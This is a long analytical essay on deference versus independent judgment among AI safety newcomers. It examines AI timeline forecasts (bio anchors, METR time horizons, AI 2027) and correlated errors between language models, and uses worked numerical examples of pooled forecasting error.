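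Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions would take at least a career, and that he couldn't have settled them as a young man starting out. Between about 2016 and 2019, he had also told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai suggested that people had trusted Yudkowsky to choose a strategy because he was good at explaining the background to the problem, which is a different skill. The discussion ended with Benson-Tilsen accusing Dai of arguing against a position Benson-Tilsen didn't hold and banning him from commenting on his posts.

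Dai's objections are good evidence that deference played a part, because they show that someone with the same information could reach a different view. Benson-Tilsen's account of his motives also suggests deference, although it includes two reasons besides Yudkowsky. People who like mathematics will tend to choose technical research over political persuasion even if nobody leads them to it.

It is harder to show that the choice was a mistake. Nobody knows whether a campaign against AGI would have persuaded anyone in 2010, and one commenter thought Yudkowsky's warnings had mainly drawn talented young people into building AI. If that is right, more persuasion might have made things worse.

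### One wrong number in the biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report offers a better test, because people could later check its numbers. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when developers would be able to afford that much. She answered the first question with a weighted average of several "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs. For the second, she projected the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

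Scott Alexander looked back at the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Most of the gap came from the rate of improvement in algorithms, which they had put at 30% a year and the later estimate put at 200%. When John Crox put the later figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

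This parameter mattered more than the anchors. If developers needed 10¹² times as much effective compute as they had in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. The same estimate of algorithmic progress applied to every anchor, so averaging over anchors could not reduce the error in that estimate.

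Cotra based that estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed task halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that nobody has achieved yet. A growth rate of 30% a year corresponds to halving about every 32 months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was easy.

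The people who copied her date seem to have gone wrong partly because they deferred and partly because everyone lacked the later research. The evidence available in 2020 was thin, and someone who carefully read the same paper would also have underestimated the growth rate, though probably by less. But Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress, and that many of them would want to change her assumptions. Someone who simply deferred to her median missed that warning. A blogger called Nostalgebraist quoted it in a critique, arguing that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

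Yudkowsky had argued that the whole method was unsound and the date too late. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date, but that the paradigm change he gave as his main reason has not happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends Yudkowsky, arguing that the recent practice of having models reason at length before answering is roughly such a change. The post also objects to averaging the anchors, because they all come from the same unreliable process. One anchor counted the computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history, and more than 90% of it belonged to nematode worms. The post takes this as a reason to suspect the other anchors too.

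The post concludes that the report "probably made the EAs' policies worse", but does not identify a decision that would have gone differently. No one has shown that the original forecast was wrong either, because transformative AI has not arrived. Cotra defined it as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, and one commenter on the dispute over Open Philanthropy still gives a median arrival date of about 2045. Alexander judges her date against the dates that people in the field now find plausible. If deference has also shaped those dates, they are a poor standard for judging hers.

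### What Open Philanthropy's staff believed

In December 2025, Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and asked readers to correct him. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the Oxford part of effective altruism had thought AGI was probably more than thirty years away and the chance of catastrophe was below 10%, and that these views had controlled funding. His main examples were Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%.

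The replies contradicted him about Oxford. One person had run an exercise in 2017 in which eight staff members of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, each drew a curve showing when they expected AGI, without seeing anyone else's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, sixteen years before Cotra's date. The eight were colleagues and had presumably heard many of the same arguments, but they did at least record their estimates separately.

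The evidence about Open Philanthropy was more mixed. Under the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter wrote that many staff had put the risk above 10% and had median timelines under thirty years, and that most of the AI safety funding had targeted such scenarios. Another described a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with the funder. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that discussing them openly would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger.

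Yudkowsky had said in advance that private disagreement would not change his mind unless the dissenters had controlled money or publicity. He also pointed out that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for criticisms of its views, all the prizes went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk.

If the private accounts are accurate, the published reports gave a narrower and later range of dates than the staff themselves held. Outsiders mostly saw the reports, not the disagreement among senior people. The newcomers' shared error would then have come partly from what senior people chose to publish, and deferring less to any one person would not have revealed the unpublished opinions.

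### Everyone using the same graph

Forecasters can share an error without deferring to one another, because they may all rely on the same measurement. For example, METR, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the time horizons of AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. A graph of these horizons shows exponential growth since 2019.

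Many people's beliefs depend on this graph. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures straight from METR. The careers charity 80,000 Hours presents the graph as one of the main pieces of evidence in its episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The AI Futures Project's original forecasting model used METR's measurements to predict when AI would take over coding, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland brought their dates forward in early 2026 partly because METR's newer data showed faster growth. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has also published a simplified version of the AI Futures model, so if Ines compares the two models' answers, she is largely comparing two versions of the same forecast.

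In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which it explained in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR runs each model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its success rates. If the model's time horizon is *h*, the curve gives its chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The old procedure included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models this raised the estimated horizon, and removing the penalty cut recent models' figures by up to 20%.

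The correction was small compared with other uncertainties. The suite contains few long tasks, so the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the curve's shape. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance could only have improved. The horizon fell because the curve could be steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks.

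The table shows how much such changes shift dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that horizons double every four months. At that rate, a 20% cut in horizons means models reach any given horizon 1.3 months later (4 × log₂(1/0.8)).

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Delay if horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Up to 1.3 months |
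| Counting all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 12 to 9 hours (Opus 4.6) | 1.7 months |
| Adjusting for errors in estimated task lengths | 12 to 7.6 hours (Opus 4.6) | 2.6 months |
| Using only tasks that are not public | 12 to 7.2 hours (Opus 4.6) | 3 months |
| Using human times 5 to 18 times shorter | 5 to 18 times lower | 9 to 17 months |

The last row comes from a more hostile critic, Witkin, who points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour. On tasks from METR's own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. The table assumes that all the human times are too long by the same factor, which delays the dates but doesn't change the growth rate. Witkin doubts that the errors are so uniform. If experts' speed advantage is largest on long tasks,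 the true growth is slower than the graph shows.

Witkin also suspected that models had seen solutions to many of the tasks during training. METR's own check found that leaving out public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, with Opus 4.6 as the main exception. This weakens that objection but doesn't address his objection about human times. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates.

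The mistake METR corrected spread through shared evidence, so anyone who used the figures before 3 March 2026 inherited it, however independently they reasoned. But METR publishes its code and much of its data, so outsiders could check other parts of the work. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which largely determined the results for the leading models of 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data, and a statistician who works with METR agreed with its way of calculating the 80% time horizon.

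Deference matters more for how far people trust the graph. One of the measurement's main authors wrote in a note on its limitations (METR 2026) that many people overstated its precision. METR's published confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. People who got the number second-hand often didn't hear the caveats, as with Cotra's warning about algorithms.

### An outsider checks the AI 2027 model

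In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. A pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, examined its timeline model line by line. Much of his critique concerned the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, which he thought the team had not justified.

An example with invented numbers shows why such an assumption can dominate a forecast. Suppose horizons now double in four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it starts. A horizon of 15 minutes would reach 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, after 25 months, and a horizon of one minute would take 30 months. If the doubling time stayed at four months, they would take about 38 and 53 months. The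 accelerating curve makes the forecast depend much less on what AI can do now, which people can measure.

In response to the critique, Lifland released a new version of the model that dealt with some of the problems. The critique also found things that more casual readers had missed. One writer who praised it had already run the model's code himself. He had found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but he hadn't noticed how strange it was, or several other faults that titotal described. Many readers may have had similar vague doubts, but unlike a detailed critique, these rarely reach the people who built the model.

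The same writer disagreed with titotal's practical conclusion. Titotal thought people should not popularise such forecasts, because readers were making serious life decisions based on a weak model, and he recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The writer replied that doing nothing is also a bet. Someone who thinks AGI is a few years away might go straight into government, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise, and no plan suits both cases. Titotal could be right about the model but wrong about what to do, because checking a forecast's calculations doesn't settle how to act on it.

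Senior people sometimes keep their doubts to themselves too, so others don't benefit from their independent judgment. In the discussion about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he had thought the title *AI 2027* would damage its authors' credibility if 2027 passed quietly, but hadn't told them because he expected it to have no effect. A member of the team replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Another stressed that the scenario had never been a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have made a mistake.

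### An insular field

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the problem goes beyond particular forecasts. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk have largely left universities for AI companies and nonprofits, where they can work faster. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, share houses and date each other, and publish on LessWrong instead of in journals. A few donors connected to effective altruism pay for much of the work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

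The article's clearest example is mechanistic interpretability, the direction Ines favours. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the leadership of the AI company Anthropic and to associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to the area ignored their work and rediscovered existing methods. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more practical explanation: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

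If they are right, newcomers can crowd into interpretability without believing it is the best direction. Some go where the funding is, some follow their supervisors, and some may have good reasons. The article relies on interviews and examples, so it cannot separate these causes or show that insiders make more shared mistakes than a more open field would. Outside scrutiny also takes time. Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere.

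People in the field also choose which outsiders to ignore. In a comment on Clarke's post, Geoffrey Miller described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. If a well-known sceptic such as Gary Marcus says that current methods can't lead to AGI, people who distrust him may become more confident that they can. This correlates their errors, as deference does, because they are all reacting to the same person. Miller also thought the field neglected whole disciplines, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

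Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The growth may not make applicants' views more varied, because people who want a place have good reason to learn what the mentors already think.

### Asking the same AI models

Unlike Clarke's respondents, Ines can also ask an AI model when transformative AI will arrive and which research direction looks best, and so can every other applicant. If all twenty newcomers in the worked example gave a weight of 0.9 to one model as accurate as the expert, the field's error would again be 0.81.

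Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

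On hard questions, this makes agreement between two models weak evidence. Suppose a question has four possible answers and each model is right 40% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right 16% of the time and both are wrong 36% of the time. If they chose among the three wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong one 12% of the time, and an answer they agreed on would be right 57% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as on the leaderboard, that figure falls to 43%. This is barely above the 40% for one model alone, so Ines would learn almost nothing more from the second model.

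The effect on the field is similar. Suppose the twenty newcomers split evenly among four models, each with an error of 1. The field's error would fall from 0.81 to 0.21 if the models' errors were independent, but only to 0.57 if their correlation were 0.6. The 0.6 is invented, since the leaderboard figure measures something slightly different and nobody can yet score models on when transformative AI will arrive.

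Both studies used questions with known answers. The overlap could be greater on AI risk, because the models learned about it from many of the same reports and forum posts. If Walter's essays are among them, a model's answer may already reflect his opinion, and Ines would count that opinion twice by treating the model as a second adviser. She could make better use of a model by asking it for the strongest objections to Walter's view and checking them herself.

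Deference to a model is also harder to notice. People who follow Cotra or Walter usually know whose view they have taken, but someone who has spent an evening questioning a model may feel she has worked out the answer herself. On a survey like Clarke's, she would probably say she defers to nobody.

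## How to divide deference and independent judgment

An evening with an AI model, or with Walter's essays, gives Ines an estimate that she could barely improve on by herself. In the worked example, a newcomer who adopts the expert's estimate has an average squared error of 1.00. If she spends months forming her own estimate and gives it a tenth of the weight, her error falls to 0.90. But if all twenty newcomers form their own estimates and pool them with the expert's, everyone's error falls to 0.31. Each newcomer gains far more from the others' work than from her own, so each has a reason to leave the work to them.

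### The price of an estimate

Suppose a newcomer would spend months forming an estimate only if it cut her error by more than 0.5. It would cut her error by only 0.10, so she won't do it for herself. But if she shares it with twenty people, and it is the first estimate shared, it cuts each person's error by 0.10. The total reduction is 2.0, four times the 0.5 she requires.

Later estimates are worth less. The *n*th one cuts each person's error by

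9/((*n* + 8)(*n* + 9)).

Across twenty newcomers, the tenth independent estimate adds 0.53 in value and the eleventh adds 0.47. If the effort of making an estimate is equivalent to 0.5, the field does best when ten newcomers make their own estimates and the other ten defer.

With ten estimates in the pool, the error is 0.47, so everyone gains 0.53. The ten who made estimates spent 0.5 in effort, leaving them a net gain of only 0.03, while the other ten gain 0.53 without any effort. Any estimator could save 0.5 by stopping, and her error would rise by less than 0.03. Making estimates much easier wouldn't solve the problem. If an estimate took 0.08 in effort, only two newcomers would find it worthwhile for themselves, although the field would do best if all twenty made one.

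Benson-Tilsen leaves how to divide deference and independent judgment as an open problem in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, his 2025 list of advice for people who have to defer. He writes that often no one person should investigate a question just to stop deferring on it, even though the group would benefit if somebody did.

His earlier post *Dangers of deference* (2022) suggests that deference also reinforces itself. Someone who is going to defer anyway has little use for new information, so she stops looking for it. In the worked example, a newcomer who gives the expert a weight of 1 whatever she finds has no reason to look for new information. Benson-Tilsen adds that a borrowed opinion is discouraging to work from and hard to revise.

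### How many newcomers need to think for themselves

When errors are independent and the pool weights everyone correctly, the reciprocals of the errors add up. The expert contributes 1 and each newcomer 1/9, so with *k* newcomers' estimates the pooled error is

1/(1 + *k*/9).

The table gives this figure, and the corresponding one for newcomers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 because they share a reading list.

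| Newcomers who form their own estimates | Pooled error if they are independent | Pooled error if their errors correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

Three independent newcomers cut the error by a quarter, the next six cut it by the same amount, and the nine after that cut it by only 0.17.

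A larger field needs more people who think for themselves, but they can be a smaller share of its members. With a penalty of 0.5 for each independent estimate, the best number of independent thinkers is 10 in a field of 20, 33 in a field of 100 and 125 in a field of 1,000. A field of 1,000 can therefore let most of its newcomers defer, as long as it has a reliable way to get an eighth of them to think for themselves.

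How many newcomers should form their own estimates depends more on the shared reading list than on the size of the field. In the right-hand column, only the first three estimates are worth the effort for a field of twenty. Asking the other seventeen to think for themselves would waste their time, since they would mostly repeat one another's mistakes.

Recruiting people who have read different things helps much more. Suppose nine newcomers come from three reading lists, three from each, and only those who share a list have correlated errors. Their pooled error is 0.62, while the pooled error of people from a single list never falls below 0.73, however many there are.

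An exchange under Buck Shlegeris's post *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020) also concerned correlated opinions. Shlegeris, who had been running workshops for people in effective altruism, wrote that they generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo replied that on any issue where the movement is systematically wrong, the longest-serving members will have the worst opinions, and nobody will notice because everyone shares them.

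Another commenter, Linch, wondered whether a movement should accept this risk. Investors will back start-ups that each pursue one idea, as long as they don't all pursue the same one, and perhaps the world should treat social movements the same way. Ngo answered that a mistaken start-up eventually fails, whereas a mistaken movement can go on attracting money and people and put them all to work on the wrong thing. His answer applies to AI risk, where a research direction can stay popular for years without anyone learning whether it reduces the danger.

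David Manheim thought the correlation made outside opinions more valuable, even if they were slightly worse on average. The worked example supports him, even when the outsiders are a good deal worse. Nine newcomers from one reading list have a pooled error of 0.77. Adding nine more from the same list reduces it to 0.75. Adding instead three outsiders with independent errors of 18, twice as inaccurate as the newcomers, reduces it to 0.68.

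### Five questions and twenty newcomers

Ines's field has more than one thing to find out. Suppose a forecast of transformative AI depends on five questions:

- how fast computing power will grow
- how fast algorithms will improve
- how long investment can keep rising
- how well test scores predict useful work
- how much AI will speed up AI research

The expert has an error of 1 on each question, and a newcomer who studies a question has an independent error of 9. The table gives the average pooled error over the five questions for several ways of organising the twenty newcomers.

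| Arrangement | Estimates the newcomers must form | Average error | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the expert | 0 | 1.00 | One opinion looks like twenty-one |
| Everyone estimates all five, and reports these figures separately from their beliefs | 100 | 0.31 | People skip the work |
| The same, after everyone's estimates have drifted halfway to the expert's | 100 | 0.48 | Nobody notices the drift |
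| Each newcomer estimates one question, with four people on each | 20 | 0.69 | People crowd onto the popular questions |
| Five explorers estimate all five | 25 | 0.64 | Explorers become too attached to their own views |
| All twenty estimate the one question the expert recommends | 20 | 0.86 | Nobody studies the other four |

### Saying whose view it is

If everyone reports two numbers, the field gets the lowest error in the table, but this is also the most demanding option. Lewis supports the practice, although he wants people to defer almost completely in what they believe. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he accepts that modesty can be parasitic, because nobody would discover anything if everybody just worked out which consensus to follow. Someone who publicly argues for a view she privately doubts still does useful work, because if many people do this, one of them may find a better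 path.

Lewis thinks people should usually publish their own impressions, and he illustrates why with the oak tree. Adam's impression is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice modestly moves to 0.6, but Adam doesn't move. Charlie's own impression is 0.4. The average of the three impressions is 0.53, but if Charlie uses Beatrice's revised figure he gets 0.6, because he has counted Adam one and a half times. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis agreed that this practice could break down if people mistakenly published their modest figures.

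Some forecasters compromise by publishing a single figure close to their own impression. Based on the earlier calculation of drifting estimates, this does little harm if the figures have moved only slightly towards the expert's.

Benson-Tilsen's tools mostly concern what to say when one does defer. He advises people to name the source of each idea and to separate what they have added from what they have taken. Instead of "AI alignment is hard", a newcomer might say that all the experts whose writing makes sense to her think so, but that she hasn't tried it herself. Her listeners then know that her own contribution is a judgment about which writing makes sense. If a critic challenges her, she can ask him to win the argument with the expert she is relying on. Benson-Tilsen wants people to treat this as a respectable answer, so that they don't pretend to have worked everything out or spend weeks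 researching a reply to every challenge.

He makes a stronger claim in *The problem of graceful deference*, where he writes that the field could have avoided its shared mistakes about strategy without deferring less: "We just have to say that we're deferring." This is only partly right, because saying so would correct the field's overconfidence but wouldn't add to its knowledge. If twenty newcomers all say "2035, because Walter thinks so", a funder will know that she has one opinion, not twenty, and won't treat the agreement as evidence. She can also check whether Walter really holds that opinion. But her best estimate will still have an error of 1.00, because nobody has told her anything that Walter didn't know.

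### One question each

Newcomers can reduce the work by each studying one question and deferring on the rest. Benson-Tilsen suggests picking a question each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the others for now. In the table, this takes a fifth of the work of estimating everything and gives the field nearly half of the improvement. If the effort of each estimate counts as 0.5, it is slightly better for the field than having everyone estimate all five questions. The best arrangement at that level of effort has ten people on each question, so each newcomer would study two or three.

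Dividing the questions also saves people from learning five subjects badly, because they usually spend the first weeks on a subject learning its vocabulary. If a fifth of the time produces only a tenth of the information, the field's error is 0.82 when everyone studies all five questions and 0.69 when they specialise. If a fifth of the time produced a fifth of the information, the error would be 0.69 either way.

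Newcomers who defer on most questions need to know which ones. Shlegeris borrows an idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry", and Lean assumes the step is true and checks the rest. Shlegeris wants people to lay out their reasons for working on AI safety in the same way and mark every step they have taken on trust. They can still believe the conclusion, but they will know what kind of news should change their minds.

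He was thinking of his own experience. When he first heard that a superintelligence would be a big deal and that nobody knew what goal to give it, he was convinced that technical research was useful. He later saw gaps in the argument. AI systems might gain power gradually, some other technology might transform the world sooner, or it might be too early for anyone to do useful work. He thinks all three objections have good answers, and he doesn't regret having believed the argument, but he regrets not knowing that he had only a sketch of it. He also once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help align powerful systems if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

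Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was a step of this kind. A reader who kept such a map would have known that the estimate was still unchecked, even while accepting her date.

Joey Savoie, who co-founded an organisation that helps people start charities, adds in *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) that the questions people take on should change with experience. Savoie contrasts two donors. John has read one book on effective altruism and gives to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Sally has spent several hundred hours on the subject and knows of opportunities that most people have missed, but she splits her donation evenly among the movement's funds because she assumes their managers know best. Savoie thinks John has done the right thing and that Sally's deference is a real loss.

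He would have someone like John check whether GiveWell is the best evaluator, but not second-guess its choice of charities. Someone who has worked in the movement for years should look for its biggest weaknesses. He also thinks people should defer less on questions that depend on values. GiveWell's staff know more than a donor about malaria, but they have no advantage in deciding how much extra income is worth as much as a life. Ines could accept Walter's date and still decide for herself how to weigh a small chance of extinction against the harm AI does now.

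Stefan Schubert objected in the comments that effective altruists probably defer too little. He argued that most people give their own beliefs far too much weight, and that the movement has probably not corrected for this enough. He added that newer members who criticise a long-standing practice should consider that very smart people have usually thought about it for much longer. Savoie replied that an unconventional project can be worth a great deal even if it is likely to fail, and that experienced people had advised against several organisations that did well. One of his examples was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed five months later, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud. This shows how hard it is to tell when ignoring experienced people has turned out well, though it doesn't refute Savoie's general point, since his other example was his own organisation.

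Kokotajlo also commented that he doubted effective altruists defer more than other people and thought they were just more open about it. But he wanted them to defer less on average, and said their deference had frustrated him on subjects he knew well, such as AI timelines. Four months later, he was among the people respondents to Clarke's survey most often said they deferred to.

Specialising fails if everybody picks the same speciality. Newcomers will tend to choose the most discussed questions, because more has been written about them and there are more people to impress. Specialising also leaves the links between questions unchecked. Five people could each be right about one part of a forecast while the formula that combines the parts is wrong, and titotal found several such faults in the *AI 2027* model only because he read all of it.

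### A few explorers

A field could instead ask a minority of newcomers to investigate widely and let the rest defer. If five newcomers study all five questions, the error falls to 0.64, and the other fifteen can do other work.

Emrik, in a comment on *Deference Culture in EA*, describes three roles. Decision-makers, such as people with money to give away, need accurate beliefs and should defer whenever someone else has better information. Their views are then mostly second-hand, so others should be careful about deferring to them. Explorers look for insights the community has missed, so they should avoid thinking like everyone else. It doesn't matter if they are wrong about things other people already have right. Experts produce forecasts for others to rely on and must take care not to start a cascade. Nobody plays a single role all the time, and Emrik suggests noticing which one each task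 calls for.

Lewis imagines a similar partnership between eccentric geniuses who come up with ideas and sober people who weigh them. He thinks the same person may rarely be good at both. Some people can't bear to spend their lives on a view they think is probably a dead end, so the best researchers may have to be overconfident. He thinks the community should moderate this overconfidence and treat it as a drawback of doing research, not admire it.

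The explorers bear that burden. If they fully believe their own estimates, their beliefs have an error of 9, while the people who listen to them have an error of 0.64. Exploring also takes time they could have spent building a conventional career. Volunteers are likely to be people already convinced of something unusual, which makes them less like independent observers and more like advocates. A funder could reduce both problems by paying newcomers to explore for a fixed period and choosing them partly for what they have studied before. If Ines's fellowship paid her to check Walter's assumptions for three months, whatever she concluded, the free-rider problem would largely disappear.

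Exploring also affects what people work on. In the earlier example with two approaches, eight of the twenty people should work on the less promising one, and a newcomer can be one of them without believing in that approach. If she thinks ten research agendas are equally likely to be right, she will usually achieve more by committing fully to one than by splitting her time equally among them.

### Writing the answer down first

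The easiest safeguard is for people to write down an estimate before they see anyone else's, which takes a few minutes once they have done the thinking. The experiments described earlier support this, since contact harmed groups mainly when people saw others' answers before committing to their own.

It's too late for Ines to estimate her date independently, because she read Walter's forecast before she applied. Writing her estimate down now can prevent only further drift. The safeguard will work better for questions on which no one has published a view, such as how a new model will perform on a test or whether a particular research proposal deserves money. A programme could ask its new fellows for such forecasts in their first week, before they meet their mentors. If it chose questions that resolve within the year, it would also start to build a record of who is accurate.

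Writing first does nothing about mistakes that the fellows share because they took the same introductory course.

### Asking experts where to look

An anonymous comment under *Dangers of deference* suggests a different division. The commenter wrote that explorers should defer to others about what information is valuable, but not about what is true. When someone the commenter trusts is confident of a surprising claim, the commenter makes a note to investigate what that person investigated and judge it independently, rather than adopting the claim.

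Benson-Tilsen liked this and described a related method that he finds difficult. He tries to build a theory of how another person sees the world and defers to them about what their theory is, without deciding that it's correct. He can then hold several inconsistent theories at once. Shlegeris similarly distinguishes between learning what a speaker believes and "scrapping them for parts", which means taking whichever of the speaker's points hold up individually.

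This uses an expert's experience well, since learning which questions matter takes years and checking one may take weeks. But it tends to draw everyone to the same questions. If Walter thinks computing power is the question to study and all twenty newcomers study it, the error on that question falls to 0.31 while the error on each of the others stays at 1.00. The average error is 0.86, much worse than the 0.69 they would get by spreading out evenly.

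Walter may be right that his question matters most. Suppose it matters three times as much as each of the others. Assigning all twenty newcomers to it gives a weighted average error of 0.70, spreading them evenly gives 0.69, and putting eight on his question and three on each of the others gives 0.66. Some newcomers should follow his advice, but not all, and someone has to keep track of how many already have.

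Newcomers may also mistake one kind of deference for the other. Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many people entering the field, has watched them go around workshops asking established researchers what was important and what they should work on. He says he never found a way to make them see that they were picking up a consensus to defer to.

### When independence is worth the trouble

An independent estimate helps the field only if somebody pools it with others. Otherwise Ines would do better to defer on the date and spend the months on research.

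Newcomers' independent judgment also helps most when there are few independent sources already. Twenty newcomers cut the pooled error from 1.00 to 0.31 when there is one expert, but only from 0.20 to 0.14 when there are five experts whose errors are independent. A field may have fewer independent sources than it seems to, though. If the five experts learned most of what they know from each other and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their pooled error is 0.68, and the newcomers can cut it to 0.27.

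Copying can reduce the number of independent sources people rely on, even when the experts are independent. *Dangers of deference* warns that people often choose whom to defer to by how many others already do. Suppose five equally good experts start with one follower each, and every newcomer picks an expert with probability proportional to that expert's current following. After many newcomers have chosen, the sum of the squares of the experts' shares of followers averages about 1/3, so the five count as about three independent judgments.

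The best number of newcomers to form their own estimates also depends on the stakes. If the decisions that depend on the forecast become twice as important, each estimate is worth twice as much for the same effort, so the best number rises from ten to eighteen.

Deference makes more sense when a decision is urgent. If a government needs advice by next week, a newcomer who would take three months to form an estimate should pass on the best view available. A field can't produce independent judgments in a crisis, so it has to collect them beforehand.

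People should also defer when they alone are making a decision that affects everyone. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who sees himself as a worker ant nudging his profession towards the truth by arguing for his own theory, but says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. Ines's own estimate has an error of 9, and acting on it would impose that error on people who had no say.

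Acting on independent judgment becomes more dangerous as more people are able to act alone. Suppose twenty researchers each know of a result that would be dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If every researcher who judges it safe publishes it, the chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If they all defer to one of them, the chance is 10%. If they judge separately but publish only if a majority agrees, the chance is less than one in a million.

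The researchers in that example are safest when they think independently but act together. Agrippa, another commenter on Savoie's post, complained that discussions of deference tend to confuse independent thinking with acting alone. He pointed out that arguments against acting alone are not arguments against investigating.
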